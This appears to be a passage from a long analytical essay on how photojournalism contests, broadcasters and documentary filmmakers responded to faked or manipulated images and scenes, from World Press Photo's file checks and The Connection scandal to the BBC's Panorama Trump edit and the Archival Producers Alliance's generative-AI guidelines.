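Exclusion rates also count entries rather than pictures, and one bad picture can disqualify a whole entry. In 2026 a single is one photograph, a story has between four and ten, and a long-term project has 24 to 30. If one picture in fifty broke a rule, at random, a ten-picture story would have an 18% chance of containing at least one such picture, and a thirty-picture project would have a 45% chance. Exclusion rates near 20% are therefore compatible with a much lower rate of rule-breaking among individual pictures. The organisers have also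 changed the maximum length of a story, from twelve pictures to ten, then to eight in 2016 and back to ten in 2017, which would change the exclusion rate even if photographers behaved the same way.

Finally, the analysts examine an unusual sample. In 2024 photographers submitted 16,420 singles, stories and long-term projects, and the analysts reviewed 141 of them, less than 1%. Juries had picked these partly for their visual impact, which is what photographers try to increase when they darken a sky or tidy a background. But everyone who entered knew that finalists would have to produce their originals, so the worst cheats had good reason not to enter. These two effects push the figure in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

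### What the excluded photographers had done

Most of the content alterations were tiny. Photographers had removed marks on a person's body, shadows, spots of reflected light and stray objects at the edge of the frame. The organisers concluded in 2016 that because the changes were so small, the photographers had not intended to mislead the jury about a picture's meaning.

Some of the judges in 2015 had disagreed. British Journal of Photography's *Image manipulation hits World Press Photo* quotes an account of the judging in which jurors first thought a change was an accident and then decided, "No, they're trying to deceive us here." Both views can be partly right. Someone who paints out a distracting light spot does it on purpose and hopes nobody will notice, even if the picture still gives a true account of the event.

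The photographers mostly apologised. Several told the organisers that they had sent the wrong file, a version made for a gallery, not a newspaper. Lars Boering, then the managing director, told TIME that he understood why photographers kept several versions, but warned them to be careful about which one they sent to a news organisation. The excuse is convenient but plausible, and it limits what the contest can reveal about journalism. If a photographer cleaned up a picture for an exhibition and gave the newspaper the untouched version, no newspaper reader was misled. The analysts compare the contest entry with the camera file, and neither is necessarily what a newspaper printed.

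Mark Baker, who chaired the sports jury in 2015, thought many photographers still hadn't grasped how strict the rules were. Ignorance became a weaker excuse after that. The guidance videos had 23,569 views by early 2016, and some of that year's excluded entries contained almost exactly the alterations the videos warned against. A second exclusion brings a five-year ban, and the organisers imposed two such bans in 2017 and two more in 2018. Those four entrants must have known about the rules, since the contest had already excluded them once for breaking them.

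Nearly everyone hands over their files when asked (99% did in 2016), and the organisers also take this as proof that photographers are open about their methods. This is weak evidence, because an entrant who refuses is certain to lose, while one who complies might still get through.

The juries confirmed the exclusions for content alteration without much debate once they saw the two versions side by side. They argued at length about toning, much of it in pictures converted to black and white, where clumsy processing can turn a dim background solid black. The professionals Campbell interviewed in 2014 had likewise broadly agreed that nobody should add or remove things in a news picture, but disagreed about how much toning was too much.

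The contest has a clear rule against altering a photo's content and enforces it consistently, but photographers still break it. Its rule on toning is harder to follow. A photographer can watch every video and still not know how dark they may make a doorway, because the answer depends partly on who is on the jury that year.

### AI tools and generated pictures

According to The Phoblographer, World Press Photo was at first willing to allow some use of AI in Open Format, its category for experimental projects, as long as the core of each project was photography with a lens. The organisers reversed this in November 2023, before judging of the 2024 contest began, as *The World Press Photo Contest’s updated AI rules* (2023) reported. During judging, they flagged three Open Format entries as possibly AI-generated, and the analysts cleared all three.

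The 2026 World Press Photo contest has no Open Format category, and every photograph must come from a camera. Its guidance, *What counts as manipulation*, automatically disqualifies any entry that uses generative fill, which invents new content for part of a picture. It also bans AI enlarging tools, such as Adobe's Super Resolution, because they add detail that the camera did not record.

The rules allow other AI tools "up to a certain extent", which again leaves the organisers and the jury to set the limit. One of them, Denoise, removes the speckle from pictures taken in poor light. At a low setting it does roughly what older software did. In 2024 the organisers found that at full strength it adds new information to the image, and the jury excluded two entries for this.

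The organisers counted those two among the 29 exclusions for toning, although adding information sounds more like content alteration. The classification matters because the contest automatically excludes images with altered content but puts toning to a jury vote. That distinction worked well when a photographer had either erased a boat or darkened a sky, but it works less well for software that redraws the texture of a face while appearing only to clean it up.

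The 2026 rules accept phone pictures only if the photographer used the standard shooting mode, and they exclude portrait mode and high dynamic range, which combines several exposures. But many phones now merge exposures and sharpen details in standard mode too, before saving the file. An analyst can compare the entry with the file from the phone, but that comparison doesn't show what the phone's software changed before saving it.

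### Staging, and whether a posed portrait counts

Comparing files cannot reveal staging. Giovanni Troilo won a first prize in the 2015 contest for a series about the Belgian city of Charleroi. Critics accused him of staging pictures, particularly one of his cousin having sex in a car, which Troilo and the cousin had arranged beforehand. World Press Photo at first let the prize stand, but withdrew it after learning that Troilo had taken another of the pictures in Brussels. Somebody could check the location, but whether the scene in the car was staged depended on what the cousin would have done that night without a photographer, and on what viewers thought they were looking at.

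The contest's code of ethics has changed its rule on staging. From 2016 to 2020, entrants could not "intentionally contribute to, or alter, the scene" by reenacting or staging events. By 2024, the rule was that they must not "intend to mislead" by doing so. The 2026 code also accepts deliberate reenactments that serve a clear purpose, if the photographer explains them in the caption.

Under the separate rule for posed portraits, a photographer may tell a subject where to stand or look, but must disclose the directions in the caption and must not show people doing things they wouldn't ordinarily do. That rule seems sensible. If a fisherman stands beside his boat and looks into the lens, any viewer can tell that he is posing. If the photographer asks him to haul in an empty net a second time, the picture looks like work in progress, and unless the caption discloses the request, it is staging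 in the sense used here. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as when a photographer asks a widow to sit by the window and look out.

Surveys could in principle detect conduct, such as staging, that leaves no trace in an image file. World Press Photo began surveying its contest entrants in 2015 for its *State of News Photography* reports. But photographers' answers to a question about staging would depend heavily on whether they thought it included posed portraits, such as one of a fisherman beside his boat. If many admitted to staging, that might mean only that many take portraits. The sample may also be unrepresentative. In the first survey, 85% of respondents were men, a share similar to that among the contest's entrants, but the organisers could not say whether this matched the profession because nobody knows how many professional news photographers there are.

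The contest looks for staging only after the jury has chosen the winners, when outside researchers check the names, dates and places in the captions and whether a news event happened. In 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2020 they found no problems with any of the winning or nominated pictures. Those pictures had already passed the file comparison, so their photographers may have been more careful than most. But finding nothing in four contests may also mean that the check is poor at detecting staging.

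A 2017 complaint shows how difficult it is to prove that a photographer staged pictures. Hossein Fatemi had won second prize for *An Iranian Journey*, a long-term project, and another photographer, Ramin Talaie, alleged that Fatemi had set up many of his pictures. Talaie listed 23, but only six were in the winning entry. Talaie had not been in Iran since 2009 and had collected the claims from other photographers there, some of whom were on bad terms with one another.

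World Press Photo hired Santiago Lyon, formerly the Associated Press's director of photography, to investigate. He interviewed Fatemi, Talaie and five people who had been present when Fatemi took the disputed pictures. A special jury then decided that the evidence was insufficient, and Fatemi kept his prize. The organisers had asked for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard of a criminal trial, which is hard to meet when the only evidence is what people remember. They also kept the interviews confidential to protect the witnesses, so other photographers could not judge whether the jury was right.

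## What did faked scenes change in television documentaries?

Television documentaries are made by crews, so a staged scene usually has witnesses. In the late 1990s British newspapers, sometimes with a crew member's help, exposed a series of faked scenes. The worst case ended in a record fine, but that film had broken rules that were already in force. Broadcasters wrote few new rules and responded mostly by checking programmes more carefully and, a decade later, by training their staff.

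### *The Connection*

Carlton UK Productions made *The Connection*, and its sister company Central Independent Television broadcast it on the ITV network on 15 October 1996. The hour-long film claimed that Colombia's Cali cartel had opened a new route for smuggling heroin into Britain. It included an interview with a cartel leader at a secret location, and it followed a courier who appeared to swallow packets of heroin, fly to London and get through customs. *The Primrose Path* (Winston, 1999) reports that about four million people watched. *Documentary and Truth on Television* (Ellis, 2005) reports that the film won eight awards and sold to 14 countries.

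The *Guardian* ran long reports on the film on three successive days in May 1998 and concluded that it was "an elaborate fake". The producer, Marc de Beaufort, denied this. *Makers Deny Faking Drugs Documentary* (Snoddy and Midgley, 1998) reported that his executive producer, Roger James, promised to back him until he saw convincing evidence to the contrary. Carlton then set up an inquiry under Michael Beloff, a barrister, and John Wilson, a former controller of editorial policy at the BBC. The Independent's *Carlton faces heavy fine for documentary* reported that after six months they had found at least eleven of the film's major claims "absolutely false".

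In December, the Independent Television Commission (ITC, 1998), which licensed Britain's commercial channels, announced its own findings. It found that the supposed cartel leader was a retired bank cashier with low-level drug connections, and that the secret location was the producer's hotel bedroom. The drug-runners were acting, and their heroin was sweets. The producer had paid for the mule's air ticket. The mule seemed to board a plane for London but stayed in Colombia. The crew filmed the rest of the journey six months later, when he was carrying no drugs, and officials at Heathrow detained him and sent him home. The ITC dropped only one of the eleven suspected breaches, because it accepted that a raid on a cartel leader's house had not been a reconstruction.

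The ITC fined Central £2 million, four times its previous record, and ordered it to broadcast an apology. It had seriously considered shortening Central's licence, and threatened to do so if it found another breach as grave. Williams (1998), in *TV fake costs Carlton pounds 2m*, put the maximum fine at £8.3 million, or 3% of Central's advertising revenue. The £2 million fine was about 0.7% of that revenue, so the threat to the licence was probably the more serious punishment.

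In the United States, CBS had based a *60 Minutes* report on the film in June 1997, and it too promised an on-air apology. The programme's executive producer, Don Hewitt, told the Associated Press, "We got snowed" (*60 minutes to apologize for airing faked documentary*, 1998).

### The rules that Central had broken

Central admitted breaching the ITC's Programme Code, which its licence required it to follow. Section 3.1 required respect for the truth, and section 3.7 required broadcasters to label reconstructions on screen. *Central Independent Television plc Fined £2M* (Prosser, 1999), a short legal note, cites the same two sections. Both predated the scandal, so any producer who had read the code would have known not to present sweets as heroin. In the week of the *Guardian*'s reports, seven months before the fine, The Media Leader's *ITC To Investigate Allegations Of Faked Carlton Documentary*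 described the requirement for truth and the penalties for ignoring it.

The case did reveal one gap in the ITC's code. The *Guardian* had also alleged that publicity for an earlier Central documentary falsely described an interview with Fidel Castro as exclusive. The ITC replied that its code applied only to broadcast material. The claim had not appeared in the programme or in an on-screen trailer, so the ITC had no power to intervene even if it was false.

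Winston agreed that the film-makers had lied and deserved exposure, but he objected to the fine. He argued that a regulator in a free society should not punish a lie unless it can show that the lie did damage, and he couldn't see how believing in a fictitious heroin route had damaged anyone. He also thought the labelling rule confused fabrication with reconstruction. For example, the ITC had treated joining two flights into one journey as an offence, but he considered it ordinary film-making.

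That is a poor example, because the cut between the flights hid the fact that the mule had not made the trip. When he finally made it, he was turned back, and the film concealed that too. The ITC also found the film unfair to a man in Manchester, whose home was shown during a drugs raid.

Winston had a better argument when he complained that the labelling rule was vague. In the BBC series *Driving School*, a learner named Maureen appeared to get up at four in the morning to practise for her test, but the crew had filmed her later in the day. The ITC's code did not apply to the BBC, but a commercial channel with the same scene would have had to decide whether it needed a label. Many viewers would not have minded that the time was faked. No label could have made *The Connection* honest, because most of what its actors performed had never happened.

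### What British broadcasters did next

Carlton assured the ITC that it had brought in new procedures and personnel, but the ITC told the company to think further about its "mechanisms and culture". The ITC's chairman, Sir Robin Biggam, also blamed the industry's shift from staff to freelancers, who sometimes had little television experience and might be filming far from any manager. He asked all broadcasters to make sure they applied the code properly, but announced no change to its wording.

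In February 1998 Channel 4 broadcast *Rogue Males*, a film about bad builders, some of whom turned out to be unemployed actors. The Independent reported that the channel apologised and reminded its staff that they must identify all reconstructions. A year later a researcher revealed that some of the men shown picking up rent boys in another Channel 4 film, *Chickens*, were from the production team. The ITC fined the channel £150,000, and the channel told the producer she would never work for it again.

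Channel 4 showed *Chickens* in 1997, before it issued the reminder, so the film is not evidence that the reminder failed. Several of the other programmes that newspapers exposed in 1999 were just as old, which makes the continuing scandals poor evidence on whether the measures of 1998 worked.

The BBC did write a new rule. In February 1999 it admitted that agencies had supplied guests for *Vanessa*, a daytime talk show, and that this had affected four items. It then added an "honesty clause" to the release form that contributors sign. A rule probably had been missing in this case, since broadcasting codes bind broadcasters, not the people they interview. A few months later a reporter from the *Sun* signed the form while posing as a nymphomaniac for a programme called *Addicted to Love*. The clause didn't stop the reporter from lying, but it gave the BBC a legal argument. The BBC withdrew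 the programme and threatened to sue.

Ellis, who was producing documentaries in those years, thinks the scandals also changed how the films looked. Directors began to keep shots they would once have cut, such as a hasty zoom or a stupid question from behind the camera. These reminded viewers that somebody was filming, although a clumsy zoom is also easy to fake. Broadcasters also turned to openly artificial formats. The most successful was *Big Brother*, and nobody could accuse its makers of pretending that the house was an ordinary home. Ellis's account is plausible, but he infers the connection with hindsight and mentions other causes, including companies that no longer wanted film crews wandering around.

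Nobody knows how common faking was. The Independent's *The camera hardly ever lies*, an article defending the industry, said that faked programmes were "a tiny fraction" of serious factual television and that the existing rules were thorough. *The Connection* supports the claim about the rules. Faking may also have been that rare, but nobody routinely compared finished programmes with the unedited footage, the way World Press Photo now compares its leading entries with camera files.

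Ofcom succeeded the ITC at the end of 2003 and consulted on replacing six older codes, including the ITC's, with a single one. Channel 4 and its rival Five later gave producers their own guidelines on "viewer trust", and told them to label any reconstruction that might otherwise mislead viewers. This partly answers Winston's complaint, because producers need not label every detail they rearrange, such as an alarm clock.

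### Two American networks make their own rules

The United States had no equivalent of the ITC's code. The Federal Communications Commission licenses stations but largely leaves accuracy to them, so each network had to decide for itself what to do about faked scenes.

On 21 July 1989, ABC's evening news reported that Felix Bloch, an American diplomat, was suspected of passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. ABC illustrated the report with a staged scene of Bloch meeting a Soviet agent, filmed to look like surveillance footage. Many viewers saw no label identifying it as a simulation. The anchor, Peter Jennings, later apologised on air, but it is unclear whether ABC then banned such scenes or only became stricter about labelling them.

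In November 1989 the president of NBC News, Michael Gartner, announced that his division would stop using re-creations, the American term for reconstructions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC to Drop News Show Re-Creations* (1989), the network had found that they confused viewers, and a senior executive conceded that criticism from respected people in the business had also played a part. The rule was therefore partly a response to criticism, although it followed a general controversy over the technique more than any single broadcast.

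Members of NBC's focus groups had trouble telling real footage from acted scenes, even though the presenters had clearly said that the programme contained re-enactments. This casts doubt on the assumption behind section 3.7 of the British code, that viewers notice a label and understand it.

But Gartner's ban covered only the news division. *Yesterday, Today & Tomorrow*, the programme that had used re-creations, moved to NBC's entertainment division, where it could keep using them as long as no news staff took part. *Just the Facts, Please*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, said the programme had belonged there all along and criticised CBS for having no plans to drop its own re-creations. The move protected the reputation of NBC News, but it is hard to see how it helped confused viewers, who would be watching much the same programme on the same channel.

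Three years later Gartner's division was in much worse trouble. In November 1992 its magazine programme *Dateline NBC* broadcast a report on the danger of fuel tanks in General Motors pickup trucks, which included a crash test in which a truck caught fire. Viewers did not know that the testers had attached model-rocket engines to the truck to make sure it would ignite. General Motors found out and sued, and *Dateline*'s presenters apologised on air in February 1993. Gartner resigned a few weeks later.

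The 1989 ban on re-creations didn't clearly apply to the truck crash test, which was staged rather than re-created. NBC may therefore have lacked a specific rule about tests, but its journalists hardly needed one to know they should mention the rockets. The network does not seem to have published any rules it adopted after the apology.

Commentators hoped that embarrassment could partly take the place of a rule. Ken Auletta, who had written a book about the networks, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *NBC News Woes Caution Industry* that shame "is always helpful" in making owners more responsible. He also thought NBC had suffered for trying to get its news cheaply. But by 1998 *Dateline* had outstanding ratings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CNN, Time Both Retract Story on Nerve Gas Use*, so its audience had evidently forgiven or forgotten the scandal.

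Even a clear rule about re-created scenes leaves a lot uncovered. A columnist in the *American Journalism Review* praised a local news director who had forbidden staff to re-create a scene without telling viewers, but then pointed to the "look live", a recorded report that ends with the reporter handing "back to you in the studio" as if the broadcast were live. Reporters also asked people to walk down hallways or repeat actions for the camera. Network rules did not bind independent filmmakers, who had no shared guidelines of their own.

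### The BBC in 2007

British broadcasters faced new scandals in 2007, this time mostly over competitions. They had invited viewers to pay for phone entries that could not win, or had made up the winners. Ofcom fined ITV £5.675 million, almost three times its previous record fine. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the rules already required competitions to be fair and barred factual programmes from misleading viewers.

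When a technical fault kept callers from getting through to a competition on the BBC children's programme *Blue Peter*, the production team had a child visiting the studio pose as the winning caller. Ofcom fined the BBC £50,000. In July 2007 the BBC disclosed more deceptions, including fictitious winners on its charity telethons.

The best-known deception of that year was a trailer for a documentary about the Queen, which the BBC showed to journalists at a press launch in July. In it, the photographer Annie Leibovitz suggested that the Queen take off her crown, and the next shot showed the Queen striding along a corridor, complaining about having to dress up. An editor at RDF Media, the company making the series, had put the shots in the wrong order, so she seemed to be storming out when she was actually on her way in. An inquiry by Will Wyatt, a former BBC executive, found that nobody had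 set out to misrepresent her, but criticised both the editing and the BBC's slowness in correcting the story. Peter Fincham, the controller of BBC One, and RDF's chief creative officer both resigned in October.

The BBC already had guidance against this. BBC World Service's *Staging events and reconstructions*, a page of advice to its journalists apparently from the early 2000s, accepts that crews can't always record events exactly as they happen, but says that "viewers should never be misled". The trailer was an awkward case because it was publicity shown to the press, like the claims about Castro that the ITC could not act on, but nobody at the BBC argued that its staff were free to mislead journalists about the Queen.

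The BBC already had rules, so it decided to teach them. The director-general, Mark Thompson, required more than 16,000 staff who worked on programmes to take a course called Safeguarding Trust, and warned that anyone who deliberately deceived the audience could expect to lose their job.

### The *Panorama* edit of Trump's speech

On 28 October 2024, a week before the American presidential election, the BBC's current affairs programme *Panorama* broadcast *Trump: A Second Chance?*, made by an outside company, October Films. It included twelve seconds of Donald Trump's speech in Washington on 6 January 2021, before his supporters stormed the Capitol. The editors had joined two passages from almost an hour apart, so that Trump seemed to tell the crowd, in a single statement, that they would walk to the Capitol and "fight like hell". The film left out his call for a peaceful protest.

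The edit became a scandal a year later, when the *Daily Telegraph* published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC board's committee on editorial standards. The director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of BBC News, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November 2025. The BBC apologised to Trump, accepted that the edit had given the mistaken impression that he had directly called for violence, and said it would not show the programme again, but it refused to pay compensation.

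The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, called the edit an error of judgement. The closest rule, in the accuracy section of the BBC's Editorial Guidelines, barred programme makers from intercutting material if the result would give a materially misleading impression of events. Under rule 7.9 of Ofcom's code (2017), broadcasters must also take reasonable care not to present or omit material facts in a way that is unfair to an individual. Existing rules therefore covered the edit, and the remedies Shah discussed with members of parliament concerned oversight, such as how the standards committee follows up a warning.

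Trump sued the BBC in Florida in December 2025. He asked for at least $5 billion on each of two claims, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Judge Keeps Trump’s $5 Billion BBC Defamation Claim Alive* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Judge Jeffrey Kuntz dismissed the claim of unfair business practices but let the defamation claim proceed without ruling on its merits, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed but tosses 1 claim* (2026).

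Reed (2026), in *Judge rebukes Trump lawyers for deposition caveat in BBC lawsuit*, reports that Trump must give evidence under oath by 22 January 2027 if he wants the case to continue, and that lawyers for both sides must appear in court on 15 December to settle the date. A trial is likely in 2027.

In court, the BBC describes the edit as routine condensing of a 70-minute speech. It denies that the Florida court has jurisdiction and argues that Trump suffered no damage, since he won the election and carried Florida by 13 points. In an American libel case, a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The BBC denies actual malice, while Trump's lawyers say it knew exactly what it was doing.

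Kuntz took a harsher view of the edit than the BBC did, writing that it amounted to "creating something different than what was stated in the speech". But the verdict will not settle whether *Panorama* broke the BBC's guidelines, because an editor can give a materially misleading impression by accident. The BBC could win on the question of malice even if the programme broke those guidelines.

### Did the training last?

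In both the Queen's trailer and the *Panorama* film seventeen years later, an editor joined genuine shots so that they suggested something that had not happened. There were other lapses in between. In June 2008, months after the training began, *Panorama* broadcast footage of boys apparently sewing clothes for the retailer Primark in an Indian workshop. The BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body, concluded in 2011 that the scene was more likely than not staged, which the reporter denied. In June 2022 *Newsnight*, another BBC programme, joined passages of the Trump speech much as the *Panorama* film later did, and a guest objected on air.

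These cases show that compulsory training did not prevent every deception, but not whether it made deception rarer. The BBC broadcasts thousands of hours of factual programmes a year, nobody counted misleading edits before or after 2007, and many of the people who took the course must have left by 2024. Outside companies made both the Queen's trailer and the Trump film, which recalls Biggam's warning about people working at a distance from the broadcaster. However, BBC managers were responsible for approving both.

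The BBC's internal response to the Trump film is better evidence about enforcement. The standards committee discussed the edit in January 2025 and again in May. According to Prescott's memo, a senior news executive replied that shortening speeches into clips was normal practice and that nobody had tried to mislead the audience. Prescott complained that managers would not accept there had been a breach. Shah later told members of parliament that the BBC should have taken formal action at the time.

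The executive was partly right. Every news programme cuts speeches, and even with a rule against misleading edits, someone has to judge which cuts mislead. But this case was easy to judge. A brief flash of white between the two passages, a common way to mark a cut, would have shown viewers that Trump had not said them one after the other.

A refresher course might have helped the person who made the edit, but it would have helped the committee less, because its members already knew about the edit and had the guidelines in front of them. The BBC published its correction in November 2025, ten months after the committee first discussed the edit.

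## Why did independent documentary film go so long without a code?

Most independent documentary directors have neither guidelines like the BBC's nor a committee to apply them. *Honest Truths* (Aufderheide, Jaszi and Chandra, 2009), a study from American University, describes those in the United States as typically small business owners who sell films to several outlets, mostly in television. Even those who work for a large channel are usually contractors. Some channels ask them to follow house rules adapted from journalism, but a director who makes a history for public television one year and a wildlife series for cable the next may work under two different sets of rules, or none.

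A film made for cinemas has even less supervision. Broadcasting regulators such as Ofcom have no authority over it, and in the United States the First Amendment protects it. When *The Connection* turned out to be fake, a regulator could fine the channel that had shown it. If the film had played only in cinemas, critics could have attacked it and festivals could have taken back its prizes, but nobody would have been responsible for writing a rule afterwards.

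### Reconstruction as part of the craft

Documentary filmmakers also staged and reconstructed scenes from early on. For *Nanook of the North* (1922), the first famous feature-length documentary, Robert Flaherty had Inuit hunters use harpoons for the camera, although they normally used guns. John Grierson, who built up British documentary film in the 1930s, called the form the "creative treatment of actuality". Aufderheide and colleagues note that he stretched the phrase to cover re-enactment and outright government propaganda. Brian Winston, who objected to the fine for *The Connection*, also criticised Grierson's phrase because it let filmmakers leave their ethical choices unexamined.

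With that history, filmmakers were unlikely to agree that reconstruction was wrong in itself. Errol Morris's *The Thin Blue Line* (1988) examines the killing of a Dallas police officer. Morris had actors re-enact the shooting several times, changing the details to match different witnesses' accounts. The film helped free Randall Dale Adams, who had been convicted of the murder. But its reconstructions were grounds for keeping it out of the Academy Awards race, according to Nieman Lab's *Documentary filmmakers publish new AI ethics guidelines. Are news broadcasters next?* (2024).

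The Academy's rules in recent years would not require that. They allow a documentary to use partial reenactment, as long as the emphasis is on fact, not fiction. Voters can still reject a film because the acted scenes bother them. But a film can meet the emphasis standard even if viewers can't tell which scenes are acted.

On that point Morris's film was fairly harmless, because its versions of the shooting contradict one another and nobody could take them all for real footage. *Mighty Times: The Children's March*, which won the Oscar for best documentary short in 2005, was a harder case. It is about the schoolchildren who marched against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, and critics complained that its makers had mixed newly filmed scenes with old footage. Aufderheide and colleagues list the film among the controversies of the time. The dispute was over whether "fabricated and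 repurposed archival evidence" had misrepresented civil rights history.

A ban on reenactment would have applied to both films, but a labelling rule like the one in British broadcasting would have addressed the problem with *Mighty Times* and left Morris's film largely unaffected. *Mighty Times* kept its Oscar, and four years later Aufderheide and colleagues found that the field still had no ethical standards of its own.

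### What directors would and would not do

*Honest Truths* draws on interviews with 45 people, usually by phone and lasting about an hour. Forty-one were directors or producer-directors with at least two nationally released productions, and four were executive producers at television organisations. The interviewers asked open questions about recent ethical problems and offered everyone anonymity. The sample is too small to show how common any practice was, but people admitted to things they might have left out of a signed questionnaire.

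The directors tried not to harm the people they filmed and to protect the vulnerable. Stanley Nelson left out a scene in which a group of high school students all said they smoked marijuana. Some directors showed their subjects the film before finishing it, which reporters rarely do. Gordon Quinn's company shared the profits of *Hoop Dreams* with everyone who had a speaking part.

The filmmakers felt much less protective towards people they considered powerful or corrupt. One director kept a political candidate from learning that the film was about the candidate's opponent. Another got access to a prisoner by writing on BBC letterhead, although he didn't work for the BBC.

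Filmmakers' duty to viewers was more abstract. They wanted the film as a whole to be truthful, and many accepted smaller deceptions for what they called a "higher truth". Many thought it trivial to have somebody walk through a door again. One director got her subjects to hold an annual event early, reasoning that the conversation she wanted would happen in that city eventually anyway. Another director, filming a man who had lost his family and had no pictures of them, used a stranger's home movies from a flea market. The director was sure that 99% of viewers thought they showed the man's own childhood.

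The filmmakers disagreed about how to use archive material. Some would use only pictures from the exact place and year. Peter Miller insisted on this for the Holocaust, because deniers would exploit any mistake. But he also said that pointing out that a blurry figure was somebody else "would ruin the scene". Jon Else once changed the picture on a television set in one of his films because he couldn't license the baseball game on it. He called this the most deliberate falsification he had ever committed. His test was whether the audience knows what it is getting.

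They were stricter about reconstructions. Most thought viewers must somehow be able to recognise them, and Nelson wanted to be "99.9 percent sure" that they would. Some directors were also glad when a channel applied standards. One had invented a campaign commercial to go with a genuine radio recording. Her broadcaster asked whether the commercial was real, and she had to take it out.

### Why they resisted a code

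The directors shared so many principles that they could presumably have written some of them down. Their main objection was that every case is different. In Documentary magazine's *How Do You Keep the Real in Reality?*, Else asked how anyone could write rules without sucking "all the life out of documentary". Yet he also said that filmmakers had been falsifying evidence for decades, that most had done it at some time, and that they probably needed something simple, like a Hippocratic oath. He thought it would help them resist executives who wanted films that were "too good to be true".

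Aufderheide proposed basing a code on principles, since the possible situations are endless. The Society of Professional Journalists does much the same. But a principle such as "honor the viewer's trust" doesn't settle the case of the flea-market home movies, because the director who used them believed the film was honest and a stricter colleague would say it wasn't.

Directors also avoided discussing cases openly because they feared criticism or losing their next job, so they had little chance to work out common rules from real examples.

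Documentary filmmakers did manage to agree on fair use, the part of American copyright law that lets people quote from others' work without permission. In 2005 five national filmmakers' organisations issued a statement on it. The statement could save directors money on licences and make their films easier to insure, whereas an ethics code would mostly have told them what not to do. Filmmakers had no common employer when they agreed on fair use either, so the lack of one can't be the whole reason they had no ethics code.

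### Norms for the people on screen

The norms that filmmakers wrote over the following decade or so mostly concerned their duty to subjects. In 2019 the Canadian festival imagineNATIVE published *On-Screen Protocols & Pathways*, a guide to working with Indigenous communities. In 2022 the Documentary Accountability Working Group, an American group of filmmakers and scholars, published the framework *From Reflection to Release*, which guides directors through a production with questions about consent, power and the well-being of the people in the film. The group also wants directors to treat audiences with care, but its framework is not a set of rules about altered pictures or acted scenes.

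This matches what directors said in 2009. They often spent a year or more with their subjects and might have to face them after the premiere, while the viewers were strangers. Communities that outsiders had filmed badly could also complain and press for change, but misled viewers have no group to do this for them, and many never find out they were misled.

### A synthetic voice, and then fake archive photographs

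In 2021 Morgan Neville revealed that in *Roadrunner*, his film about the late chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, he had used an AI-generated version of Bourdain's voice to read out one of Bourdain's emails. NBCU Academy's *Welcome to the ‘Wild West’ of Generative AI in Documentaries* describes the uproar and quotes Neville's remark to The New Yorker: "We can have a documentary ethics panel about it later." Talkhouse pointed out that Bourdain had written the words himself. Viewers, however, would have thought that he had also been recorded saying them.

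The first widely supported guidelines on AI came from archival producers, who find, check and license old photographs and footage for documentaries. In 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, an archival producer named Rachel Antell was working on a historical film when the directors brought her images they had generated with AI. The images looked just like archive photographs, and some showed periods before cameras were common. Antell asked how the directors planned to tell the audience. She told Nieman Lab that they had no plan, because "this is the Wild West".

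That summer Antell, Jennifer Petrucelli and Stephanie Jenkins began the meetings that became the Archival Producers Alliance. In November The Hollywood Reporter published the group's open letter, signed by over 100 professionals. They said productions had pressed members to use fake historical images and AI-generated newspaper clippings to save time and money. A committee of seventeen met weekly from January to March 2024 to draft guidelines. After consulting lawyers, insurers and broadcasters' standards staff, the Alliance launched the final text at the Camden International Film Festival in September.

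### What the Alliance recommends

The Archival Producers Alliance's *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* (2024) does not rule out generated material. It asks filmmakers to value genuine sources and to make clear to the audience what is generated, for example with an on-screen caption, a distinctive frame around the picture, or a remark by the narrator. It advises against relying only on a notice at the start or end, because viewers may miss it and often see films in excerpts.

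The production team should keep a cue sheet for generated items, like the ones productions already keep for music. For each item, it records the prompt, the software version, the date, any reference material and where the item appears in the film.

The drafters ask for particular care when a filmmaker makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters or creates footage of a real event or place, or generates a realistic historical scene that never happened. They also ask anyone who simulates a real person to consider consent, and to take extra care if the person can't give it.

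All of this is advice, which the drafters word as "encourage", "suggest" and "strongly advise". They exclude minor retouching, restoration and enlargement from the guidelines, so the filmmaker decides when a small change becomes misleading. World Press Photo, by contrast, bans some AI enlarging tools.

The drafters place generated scenes on a continuum with traditional reenactments, but consider generated scenes riskier because they take so little time and money to make. Antell argued that people who spend thousands of dollars on actors and cameras will take care to get a scene right. That sounds plausible, but the makers of *Mighty Times* also went to the trouble of filming new scenes, and people still accused them of misrepresenting history.

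Other documentary makers would go further than the Alliance. For *All Bets Are Off for AI and Documentary*, Cizek and anlen (2025) asked filmmakers and artists for their views. The director Jazmin Jones refuses to use AI, and another director, Dylan Reibling, wondered whether generated pictures can count as documentary. Cizek and anlen want labels that give the model, the dataset and the prompt. The Alliance would put the prompt on the cue sheet, which audiences do not normally see.

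### Whether a scandal prompted the guidelines

In April 2024 Netflix released *What Jennifer Did*, about Jennifer Pan, a Canadian woman convicted of murder after a 2010 attack on her parents. The film shows cheerful photographs of her while a friend describes her as "bubbly, happy, confident". The technology publication Futurism noticed mangled fingers, misshapen features and an overlong front tooth in them, and accused the filmmakers of using AI. 404 Media called the images "clearly AI-generated".

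An executive producer, Jeremy Grimaldi, denied it. He told the Toronto Star that the foreground was "exactly her" and that only the background had changed, to protect the person who had supplied the photographs. His account doesn't explain the tooth or the fingers, though outsiders would need the original files to settle the question. Even if he was right, the makers had altered the content of the photographs, and a news agency like the Associated Press would have rejected them for that alone.

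Futurism published its story at about the time the Alliance presented its draft to a conference in April. The committee had written the draft in the preceding months, so *What Jennifer Did* cannot have prompted it, although the film came out before the final version. *Roadrunner* is a more likely influence, since the guidelines have a section on simulating real people's faces and voices, but they do not mention the film. The Archival Producers Alliance's 2023 open letter, *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines*, calls for standards "in response to the new technology" and refers to that year's strikes by Hollywood writers and actors.

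The most direct cause of the guidelines seems to have been what Antell and other members had run into at work, which the public had not yet heard about. The guidelines therefore come close to being a rule made in advance for fake archive photographs, but not for synthetic voices, because people had already been arguing about Bourdain's synthetic voice for more than two years.

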